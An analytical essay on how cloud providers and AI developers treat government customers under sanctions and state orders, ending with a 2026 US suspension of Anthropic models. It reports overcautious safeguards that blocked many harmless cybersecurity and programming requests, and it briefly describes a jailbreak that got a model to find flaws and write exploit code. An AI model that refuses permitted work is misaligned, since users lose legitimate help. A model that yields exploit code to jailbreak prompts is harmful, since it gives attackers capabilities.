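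A company that cannot decrypt its users' files cannot do so as a favour to any government, including its own. A government that wants one suspect's file has to demand a change to the product instead, which affects every user in the country and is much harder to hide. Britain kept its notice secret, but British users still saw the setting disappear. Eichensehr worries that technology companies, having moved from colluding with governments to sometimes opposing them, could easily switch back. Building products this way makes switching back harder, because the company would have to undo its own engineering.

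This protection has limits. Apple's principles did not stop the FBI once it had found another way into the phone. A state can also outlaw the design, and the British tribunal has yet to decide whether the Investigatory Powers Act lets the government regulate the security a company offers its customers. Buyers also have to trust the company's description of its product. Argentina's officials set their own keys and wrongly believed that nobody else could read their messages.

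### Why a hosted AI model cannot copy this

Apple can store a backup it cannot read because storage does not depend on what the data means. The server keeps the scrambled data and sends it back, and the user's phone unscrambles it. A messaging service can work the same way, since it only has to pass messages along.

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to an AI developer, but the server decrypts it on arrival. A hosted model computes its answer from the prompt's content, so it could not respond meaningfully to the encrypted text. While the model is answering, readable copies of the prompt and the answer therefore sit in the memory of a computer that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The company that controls the computer can copy both, and a government with power over that company can order it to.

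Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without unscrambling it, but it multiplies the computing work so heavily that it is impractical for models of frontier size. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to seal a running program off from the computer's operator, adds much less computing work and provides some of the same protection.

Safety monitoring creates a second copy, which lasts longer. To catch misuse, developers run classifiers, smaller models that flag dangerous requests, and these also have to read the text. Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, state A's hackers could prepare an attack on state B's power grid by asking for one harmless-looking script at a time from dozens of accounts. The developer could recognise the campaign only by comparing requests over days or weeks, so it has to keep logs, and a government can demand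 any logs the developer keeps.

A developer could delete customers' data immediately, and some offer business customers terms close to that. But it would then have trouble enforcing its own rules, including a rule of neutrality. Apple can keep its promise about backups without knowing what is in them, but a developer that promises to let no state use its model against another state's grid has to know what its customers are asking for. The more data it deletes to protect one government, the less it can do to stop another from attacking that government.

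Encryption also doesn't protect a customer from being cut off by its supplier. The US order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 would have shut down a perfectly private service too.

Open weights come closest to Apple's design. A developer that has published a model can truthfully tell every government that it does not receive prompts from people who run the model on their own computers, and that it cannot take the model back. But it gives up monitoring, so it cannot see whether A is using the model against B. B also cannot rule out a hidden loyalty in the model. Its engineers could run the file on a sealed network and record every word that goes in and out, but Argentina's officials could also watch their machines at work, and the output looked scrambled to them.

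## What did cloud providers do when their government customers were in conflict?

A government that uses a hosted AI model depends on the supplier not to switch it off. Governments have long depended on cloud providers in the same way for email, storage and office software that run on the provider's computers. In the past few years, wars and sanctions have set some of these customers against each other, and the providers have had to decide whom to keep serving. SWIFT, the Belgian network for messages between banks, had to make that decision earlier. Some of the companies acted under a legal order and others by choice.

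### Ukraine and the defence-only pledge

In 2017 Brad Smith promised that Microsoft would protect customers everywhere and would not help attack any of them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft had customers on both sides.

Hours before the invasion, Microsoft's security staff detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks. Smith wrote a few days later that the company had alerted the Ukrainian government and, within three hours, updated its antivirus program to detect the attack. Anyone who used the program got the update, whether in Moscow or Kyiv, so this part of the response treated both sides alike.

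The rest of what Microsoft did favoured Ukraine. It gave warnings and advice to Ukrainian military institutions. It helped ministries move their data to data centres elsewhere in Europe, which Ukrainian law had forbidden until a week before the invasion. In April 2022 it used an American court order to seize seven internet domains that Russian military intelligence was using to attack Ukrainian targets. By November it valued its support for Ukraine at more than $400 million.

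On 4 March 2022 Microsoft stopped all new sales in Russia. It said it was coordinating with the American, British and European authorities and that sanctions required some of the changes, but halting all new sales went further than the sanctions required at the time. Existing customers kept much of what they had until 2024. Then the EU banned the supply of business-management software to Russian companies, and Microsoft told many of these customers that it would suspend their cloud services.

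There is no public evidence that Microsoft helped Ukraine attack anyone, so the company seems to have kept to Smith's ban on offence. It did less to keep his promise to defend every customer. Ukraine's digital ministry recruited a volunteer "IT Army", which knocked the websites of Russian banks and government agencies offline, and Microsoft announced no free help for those banks or agencies. The company could answer that Russia was the invader, and lawyers who accept "qualified" neutrality would consider that a good reason. But the 2017 pledge had no exception for aggressors, so a government that read it then could not have known that it would lose Microsoft's help if it invaded a neighbour.

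### Cut off under sanctions

SWIFT calls itself neutral. In 2014, campaigners and politicians urged it to disconnect Israel over Gaza and Russia over Crimea. It refused in both cases and said it would not disconnect anyone unilaterally because of political pressure. However, it had disconnected about thirty Iranian banks in March 2012, after the EU forbade companies to provide financial messaging to banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT's chief executive called that step extraordinary and unprecedented. In March 2022, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks because an EU regulation required it to.

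SWIFT's rule is consistent. It serves every bank unless European law forbids it, and it would presumably disconnect an American or Ukrainian bank if the EU ordered it to. In practice the EU gives such orders only against its adversaries, so how well the rule protects a country's banks depends on the country's relations with the EU.

SWIFT did not keep to the rule in 2018. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and was restoring its sanctions, while the EU still supported the agreement. The EU had updated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, to cover the American measures. The US Treasury secretary warned that SWIFT could face sanctions. That November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, calling the decision regrettable and saying that it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. No European law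 required the suspension. SWIFT gave way to the United States because the US government could cut it off from the dollar economy.

Microsoft's hardest case involved an order from its own government. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, a treaty court with 125 member states, had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an executive order that authorised sanctions on people connected with the court, starting with its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies need a licence to provide services to anyone under these sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, implemented the order through its *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 1 July.

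In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Smith replied that Microsoft had neither ended nor suspended its services to the International Criminal Court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The AP report was about Khan's account alone, so Smith's statement did not contradict it. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected.

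Who disconnected Khan is still in dispute. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that this had been the court's decision, "not Microsoft's". The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that the MPs didn't believe him. Martin Wrigley put it to him that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction and that Khan had been cut off as a result. "We did," Milward answered, adding that the court could switch its own users on and off, as Parliament can.

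Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises an article in the technology newspaper The Register. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises the same article, reports that Microsoft still maintains that the court made the decisions about its users' access.

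In both versions, Khan lost the account because of an American sanction, which is the part that matters to a foreign government. If Microsoft told the court that it could no longer lawfully serve Khan, the court had little choice, no matter who disabled the account. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in American courts, but the company announced no lawsuit on Khan's behalf.

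Other American companies seem to have reacted in the same way. When the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, an ICC judge, in 2025, he immediately lost access to Visa, Mastercard, and services from Google and Amazon, according to IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026). These companies have different policies but did the same thing, which suggests that the law decided the outcome.

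On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. *Trump administration sanctions International Criminal Court* (Gore-Langton, 2026) quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate". The same day the Treasury issued a licence, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 9, 2026* (2026), for certain dealings with the court in telecommunications and business software. The US government, not the software companies, was deciding which products the court could still buy. The court had already stopped using Microsoft's software as a precaution, as Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported in September, so nobody will learn whether Microsoft would have cut off the whole institution.

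Israel faced no equivalent measure. The International Criminal Court can ask its member states to arrest Netanyahu, but it cannot order an American company to close an Israeli minister's email account. A provider that obeys every binding order can say it applies the same rule to everyone, but that rule favours whichever side can issue such orders.

Europe's blocking statute may not do much to protect the ICC. IO+ notes that European officials are looking to it for that protection, but that a European fine for obeying Washington would rarely cost Dutch banks more than losing access to dollars. SWIFT made a similar calculation in 2018.

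### Nayara and a foreign sanction

On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in its eighteenth package of sanctions on Russia. Nayara's refinery at Vadinar, in western India, has about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The main reason for the sanctions, according to WorldECR (2025), was that the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. Microsoft, although it is a US company, then suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to its own data.

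It is not clear that Microsoft had to suspend Nayara's service. EU sanctions bind European companies and business done in the EU, but Nayara is an Indian company and Microsoft an American one. Nayara said that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and blamed it on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Microsoft's European subsidiaries must obey EU law, however, so the company had a legal reason to stop if any of them handled Nayara's account. Microsoft never publicly explained its reasoning. India's government does not recognise sanctions that other states impose without the United Nations.

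Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that Microsoft had broken its contract. The court gave notice of the case on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025). The judges closed the case without deciding whether the suspension had been lawful, but told Nayara it could return to court if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was committed to all its customers "in India and worldwide" and was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

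The suspension was only a small part of Nayara's troubles. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the company had to cut back refining because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. But an Indian official could see that a decision in Brussels had shut down the email of a company that supplies about 7 percent of India's filling stations, and that an Indian court had been able to help.

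Microsoft reversed its response to the European sanctions within days, once a court in the customer's country took up the case, but its response to the American sanctions was still in place more than a year later. Two cases cannot prove that Microsoft favours its home state. A simpler explanation is that the American order plainly bound Microsoft and carried criminal penalties, while the European rule may not have applied. A customer would see the same result either way, because American sanctions are the ones that most plainly bind an American company.

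### Unit 8200 and company policy

Nobody ordered Microsoft to stop serving Israel's military intelligence. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a mass scale. In an article contrasting Microsoft's response with Amazon's, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, notes that the investigation also linked Azure to AI systems for choosing targets in Gaza.

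Microsoft's standard terms of service already forbade the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company said it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. It announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August, according to an update to that statement (Microsoft, 2025). Employees and outside activists protested against the company's work for the Israeli military throughout this period.

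On 25 September, Smith (2025) told Microsoft employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled particular subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The ministry's other contracts continued, as did Microsoft's work to protect Israel from cyberattacks. This fits the 2017 pledge quite well, since Microsoft stopped helping with surveillance but kept helping with cyber defence.

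The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. *The Guardian*'s sources, cited by GeekWire, said the unit had moved its data out of Azure in early August, soon after the report, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions, so it is unconfirmed where the recordings are now.

Smith said that Microsoft had applied its principle "in every country around the world" for more than two decades. If so, the principle treats governments equally. But Smith named no other government that had lost a service under it, and outsiders have no list of cases to check. The other side of the war offers no comparison either, because the United States designates Hamas a terrorist organisation and Microsoft could not have sold to it under any policy.

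Smith's account of the review also shows how hard the rule is to enforce. Microsoft promises customers not to look at their content, so it examined only its own bills, contracts and messages. Smith thanked *The Guardian* for its reporting because its sources had information that the company could not see. He also wrote in the memo that "Microsoft is not a government or a country," which seems at odds with the Digital Switzerland speech. He used the line to claim the discretion that any company has over what it offers its customers.

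### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may have given up that discretion in advance. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract reportedly worth $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military, for an initial seven years. In October 2025 *The Guardian* and its Israeli partners described the terms from leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republication of +972's article, reports that the contract forbids the companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service. If that is right, neither company could do what Microsoft did to Unit 8200 without breaking the contract.

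The other reported term concerns foreign demands for data. A court that orders Google to hand over a customer's files can also forbid it to tell the customer, as American courts sometimes do under laws such as the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. Under Nimbus, the companies would alert Israel to such an order by sending it a payment. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* reports that the amount would identify the country that made the request. According to *The Guardian*, the amounts followed telephone dialling codes, so 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States (+1) and 3,900 would indicate Italy (+39). If the order forbade the company to reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels. The Jerusalem Post described the same "winking mechanism" from the leaked documents.

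Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was categorically wrong, and Amazon said it had no processes for getting round confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless. These replies don't settle whether the clauses exist, and the contract remains unpublished. No payments are publicly known. Google and Amazon may have signed the terms without ever intending to carry out the signalling, or no order may ever have triggered it.

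Google's public position also conflicts with the reported clause on use. Google has said that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. *Google and Amazon: Acknowledged Risks, and Ignored Responsibilities*, an advocacy article, argues that Google knew the risks when it signed, because its internal assessments had warned of them. It also criticises both companies for not investigating after Microsoft did. EFF wrote to Amazon about its work for Israel and got no acknowledgement.

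If the leaked terms are accurate, Israel got a promise of coded warnings that other customers didn't know they could ask for. Neither company has said publicly that it would give other governments the same terms, and Amazon seems unlikely to promise Egypt or Turkey a coded warning whenever an American court asks for their files.

### Law, policy and publicity

Binding law best predicted what the providers did. SWIFT obeyed the EU in 2012 and 2022, and American companies stopped serving the ICC officials whom Washington sanctioned. Providers followed the state that could hurt them most, which was usually their home state, though in 2018 SWIFT followed the United States.

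Company policy mattered where the law gave providers a choice. Microsoft's aid to Ukraine went well beyond any legal duty, but it matched American and European foreign policy, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would help a country that Washington disliked. The decision on Unit 8200 is better evidence of independence, because Microsoft applied its own rule to a close American ally and no government had asked it to. The decision was narrow, though, and left most of Microsoft's relationship with that ally intact.

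Publicity seems to have worked only where the provider was legally free to change course. Microsoft had its rule on mass surveillance long before August 2025, but it began the review nine days after a newspaper reported the breach. Nayara's lawsuit drew wide coverage in India and Microsoft restored the service within two days, although the lawsuit may have mattered more than the coverage. The Khan affair got at least as much attention, but because the American order stayed in force, the coverage led to denials and a disputed correction, and the account was not returned. SWIFT also resisted public campaigns against Israel and Russia in 2014, and acted against Russian banks only when an EU regulation required it eight years later.

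These are the cases that became public, and they may not be typical. Journalists learned about Unit 8200 and Nimbus from leaks, and a provider that quietly refused a government's request would have left little trace. The providers may be more even-handed than these cases suggest, or much less so.

An AI developer that monitors customers' prompts for safety could notice the kind of breach that Microsoft learned about from a newspaper. That would make it harder for the developer to claim ignorance, but it might not see the prompts of customers who use its models through another company's cloud. In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen steeply during the war in Gaza. The military got OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and OpenAI said that it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

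Losing a hosted model would also hurt a government more than losing storage hurt Unit 8200, which apparently copied its recordings and left before Microsoft disabled anything. A government could copy its documents and logs out of an AI service but not the model, so it would have to find another supplier or run a weaker open-weight model itself.

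## Who decides which countries can use a frontier model?

A foreign government's access to a hosted frontier model depends on both the developer and the developer's home state. The developer lists the countries it serves and may bar customers because of who owns them. For models that are unusually good at hacking, it also chooses individual partners. The home state can overrule these choices, as the United States did in June 2026 when it stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models.

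### Countries and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where customers may use their models. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither list. American sanctions leave the companies little choice about Iran and North Korea, but no general American ban kept them from selling a chatbot to an ordinary business in Shanghai. They left China out mostly by choice, although they would have needed the Chinese government's approval to serve the public there.

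A developer may struggle to enforce its list of supported countries because users can disguise their location and the list may not bind other companies that sell the same model. When OpenAI began blocking connections from unsupported countries in July 2024, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through Azure.

In September 2025 Anthropic added a rule barring any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by people or companies from places Anthropic does not serve. Under the rule, a Chinese group could no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore or California. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such a subsidiary to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever it operated.

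This rule favors one side, but Anthropic stated it in advance, and customers can quickly check whether they qualify. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Rosneft's 49.13 percent stake in the Indian refiner Nayara, the EU's main reason for sanctioning the company, would fall just short of it. Anthropic's argument about compulsion also applies to American developers. American law can force Anthropic to hand over data or cut off a customer, so a Chinese ministry that reasoned the same way would never buy from an American developer.

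### Partners for hacking models

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, mentions reports that Mythos had found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access in early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cyber model. Each company chose its own partners until the summer, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

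A place on a developer's list of early-access partners can matter more to a state than an ordinary subscription. If the company that runs country A's power grid is a partner and the company that runs country B's is not, A's engineers can find and fix security flaws months before hackers have an equally good tool. B benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product that everyone uses, but no partner has a reason to examine software written only for B's grid.

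The developers did not choose partners by a common standard. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented and ad hoc, with laboratories setting different ones for different parties. The European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks before the company offered it Mythos in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The same commentary mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, to use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If those reports are right, Anthropic was helping its home government carry out attacks with a model that the EU, a US ally, had to negotiate for to use in its own defence.

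### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that redirected a wide range of cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive to stop every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced the directive that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

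The directive did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. Checking users at login would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, explains that many firms' products send requests to a model automatically. An Ohio company's sales tool might call Fable 5 for an employee in Mumbai, and Anthropic would see only the company's account.

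HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic afterwards changed its privacy policy to allow the collection of citizenship and nationality data. That could make it easier to limit the next order to foreign users. The June shutdown hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which gave the government a strong reason to end it quickly. If a developer can identify its users' nationality, the government could cut off foreigners for much longer with fewer complaints at home.

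The directive treated all foreign governments alike, whether allies or rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the ban still fully covered its British staff.

### The disputed evidence

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

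The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside the company's. A senior official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate.

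Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. According to the Atlantic Council, more than a hundred security specialists signed an open letter against the order. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* quotes their argument that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders".

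The public evidence favors Anthropic, because it named the models it had compared, while the government published nothing outsiders could check. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, with a flagship product at stake, and its account changed. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, without mentioning the exploit. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

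The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations then in circulation: that the administration was already quarreling with Anthropic over military use, and that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. Nobody has confirmed the Korean explanation, but it is the most worrying one for other governments. It would mean that Washington shut the models down partly because a developer had chosen a foreign partner without its approval.

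Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If so, the government was not treating companies equally, and its motives are harder to infer from the security evidence alone.

### The "is informed" letter

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June. As lawyers had expected, it was an "is informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. For an ordinary rule, the bureau publishes a draft and takes comments first, but a letter takes effect at once. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

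Those earlier letters usually concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to an odd mismatch in the legal basis, since Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to people from everywhere. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

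Using a hosted model may not count as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But a customer of Fable 5 only sends prompts and receives answers, while the model's weights stay on the server. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

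The government has two possible replies. The first is that access may amount to a slow release of the technology, because users can train a rival model on a frontier model's answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the rules already exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein suggests the second, that an answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

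A court could have tested these arguments, but Anthropic did not bring a case. It obeyed within hours, called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June over its loss of access. HSF Kramer concluded from the episode that cooperation may bring companies better results than lawsuits. That may be good advice for an American exporter, but when companies cooperate, an order with a doubtful legal basis can work as well as a sound one, and foreign customers have to wait while the company and its government talk.

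### Americans first

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes them as more than a hundred US-based companies and federal agencies. Chatham House says all were, "unsurprisingly", from the United States.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to the Atlantic Council, his letter still limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. The foreign partners Anthropic had chosen in the spring therefore needed a second US government decision to regain access.

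At the same time, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat-intelligence reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power and dedicated staff for joint research. According to Lutnick, the company had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models.

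Anthropic's announcement makes no such offer to any government except the US government. The promise to tell Washington about threat reports before publishing them is the hardest to reconcile with equal treatment. When Anthropic catches hackers working for a foreign state, Washington will learn of it before the victims abroad can read the report. Washington would still hear first if the hackers worked for the US government.

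### Does Executive Order 14409 require anything?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown. Commentators disagree about whether it forces developers to give the government early access to their models. Fried's report for the Hudson Institute treats access as a requirement, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary review that stops short of licensing.

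*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, supports the Congressional Research Service's account. Under Section 3, agencies are to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. A developer that joins can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

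However, section 3(c) limits only what agencies may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the order in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The directive contradicted the message that developers were free to choose, but it probably did not breach the order's text.

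This gap explains why lawyers describe the order differently. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form", while HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out risky. Taking part did not protect Anthropic either. It had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials on the approach behind the order, but still received the letter after it declined to withdraw Fable 5.

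The order also gives priority to American institutions. Trump told agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He gave no such instruction about allied governments, and described the wider aim as "our global AI dominance". The text does not exclude foreigners, so a British hospital could still become a trusted partner, but neither the developer nor the US government is obliged to consider it.

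### From orders to requests

When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, it limited their release, without waiting for a letter, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and Sam Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

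As far as the public record shows, the US government needed no legal power to delay GPT-5.6, though it had used one against OpenAI's main competitor two weeks earlier. The effect on foreign customers was much the same as under an export order, except that they had no letter to read and no legal claim to test in court.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, which the June order appears to have called for. CNBC then reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. Under the reported plan, as Quartz (2026) describes it, a central government body would decide which partners could join the launch of a new model. A White House official denied that the government gives "approvals for AI releases" and said companies took part voluntarily.

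Both accounts could be accurate. The official was talking about releases and CNBC's sources about lists of partners, and a company that cares about its next launch may treat a voluntary request as an instruction. But the reported power goes further than the text of the order. Under the order, the clearinghouse only coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and developers choose partners in collaboration with the government. If CNBC's sources are right, a ministry in Seoul that wants the best cyber model now has to persuade the White House as well as the developer.

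### An unpublished rulebook

On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with leading AI companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but not open ones. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), even the companies' briefings contained no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, developers would reportedly keep a model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it.

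Foreign governments do not know whether they can be trusted partners under the White House's AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists this as an open question, and neither the EU nor Britain would comment. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that it was still secret. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

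By mid-autumn, Fable 5 was available around the world, but the rules for the next powerful model were secret. A developer that had seen the rules might know whether it could promise France early access. France could not check that promise, and if the developer broke it, the developer might not be free to explain why.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require published criteria and a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and to make emergency orders expire after thirty days unless the government renews them with new evidence. These rules would have given foreign users some warning about what might trigger a shutdown, but no chance to be heard, because the finding would go to committees of the US Congress.

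### The kill switch and the case for it

A French advisory council called the June suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning that a danger Europeans had long discussed in theory had now happened. Froman similarly compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, each a chokepoint that one state can open or close. The EU lost its newly negotiated access to Mythos within days of being offered it. At the G7 summit in France that June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced models, and Chatham House warned that it would deepen fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

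The French description of the power is fair, but the shutdown was a limited demonstration of it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly any ministry could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Washington also did not use the shutdown to extract anything from France or Germany. A government that relies on an older model in its tax system now knows that the United States could cut it off, but the shutdown did not show that Washington would do so in a dispute over trade or defence.

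The American case for keeping the power to decide which countries can use a frontier model is about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If only filters keep the public from using that ability, a jailbreak gives it to anyone with an account. States have long required licences to export encryption tools and other technology with military uses, and few people think the manufacturer alone should decide who gets them. Giving access even to an ally adds staff who might leak or lose control of the capability, and Washington cannot inspect their computers.

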